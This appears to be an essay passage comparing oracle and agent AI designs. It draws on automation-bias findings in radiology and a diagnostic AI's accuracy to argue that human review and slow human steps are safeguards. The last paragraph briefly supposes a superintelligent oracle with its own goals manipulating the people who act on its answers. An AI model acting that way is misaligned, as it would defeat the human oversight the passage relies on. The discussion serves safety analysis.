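The fact that an oracle isn't perfectly safe is not a strong objection to it, because the alternatives aren't perfectly safe either. If an agent and an oracle arrive at the same wrong plan, the agent carries it out, while the oracle needs somebody to act on it. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses between 30% and 80% of the time, depending on how the model presented them. Human review that stops between 20% and 70% of errors is not good enough to be the only safeguard, but an agent acting alone would have no human review at all.

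The human step also takes time, which is a protection. An oracle's plan for a new drug has to pass through laboratories, trials and regulators, any of which could stop it. An agent with access to computers could take thousands of actions before anyone noticed a problem. This protection lasts only while people remain free to refuse the oracle's answers. If a company feeds the answers straight into software that carries them out, the combined system is an agent.

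Agents have some advantages over oracles, such as being able to look for missing evidence and change a plan that is not working. MAI-DxO gets some of these benefits by asking for tests, although a request for a biopsy has consequences for the patient if a doctor agrees to it. An oracle that may request evidence is therefore a little closer to an agent than one that works from a fixed record. For most medical tests that seems a worthwhile trade-off, as long as a doctor approves each one.

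Refusing to consult an AI can also cause harm. On the complex cases in Microsoft's study, MAI-DxO was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 64% for physicians with reference materials. If even roughly that difference held with real patients, a hospital that refused to use the system because it was imperfect would misdiagnose more of them. This reasoning does not extend to a superintelligent oracle that might have its own goals, because the harm from one successful manipulation could outweigh the benefit of thousands of correct diagnoses.
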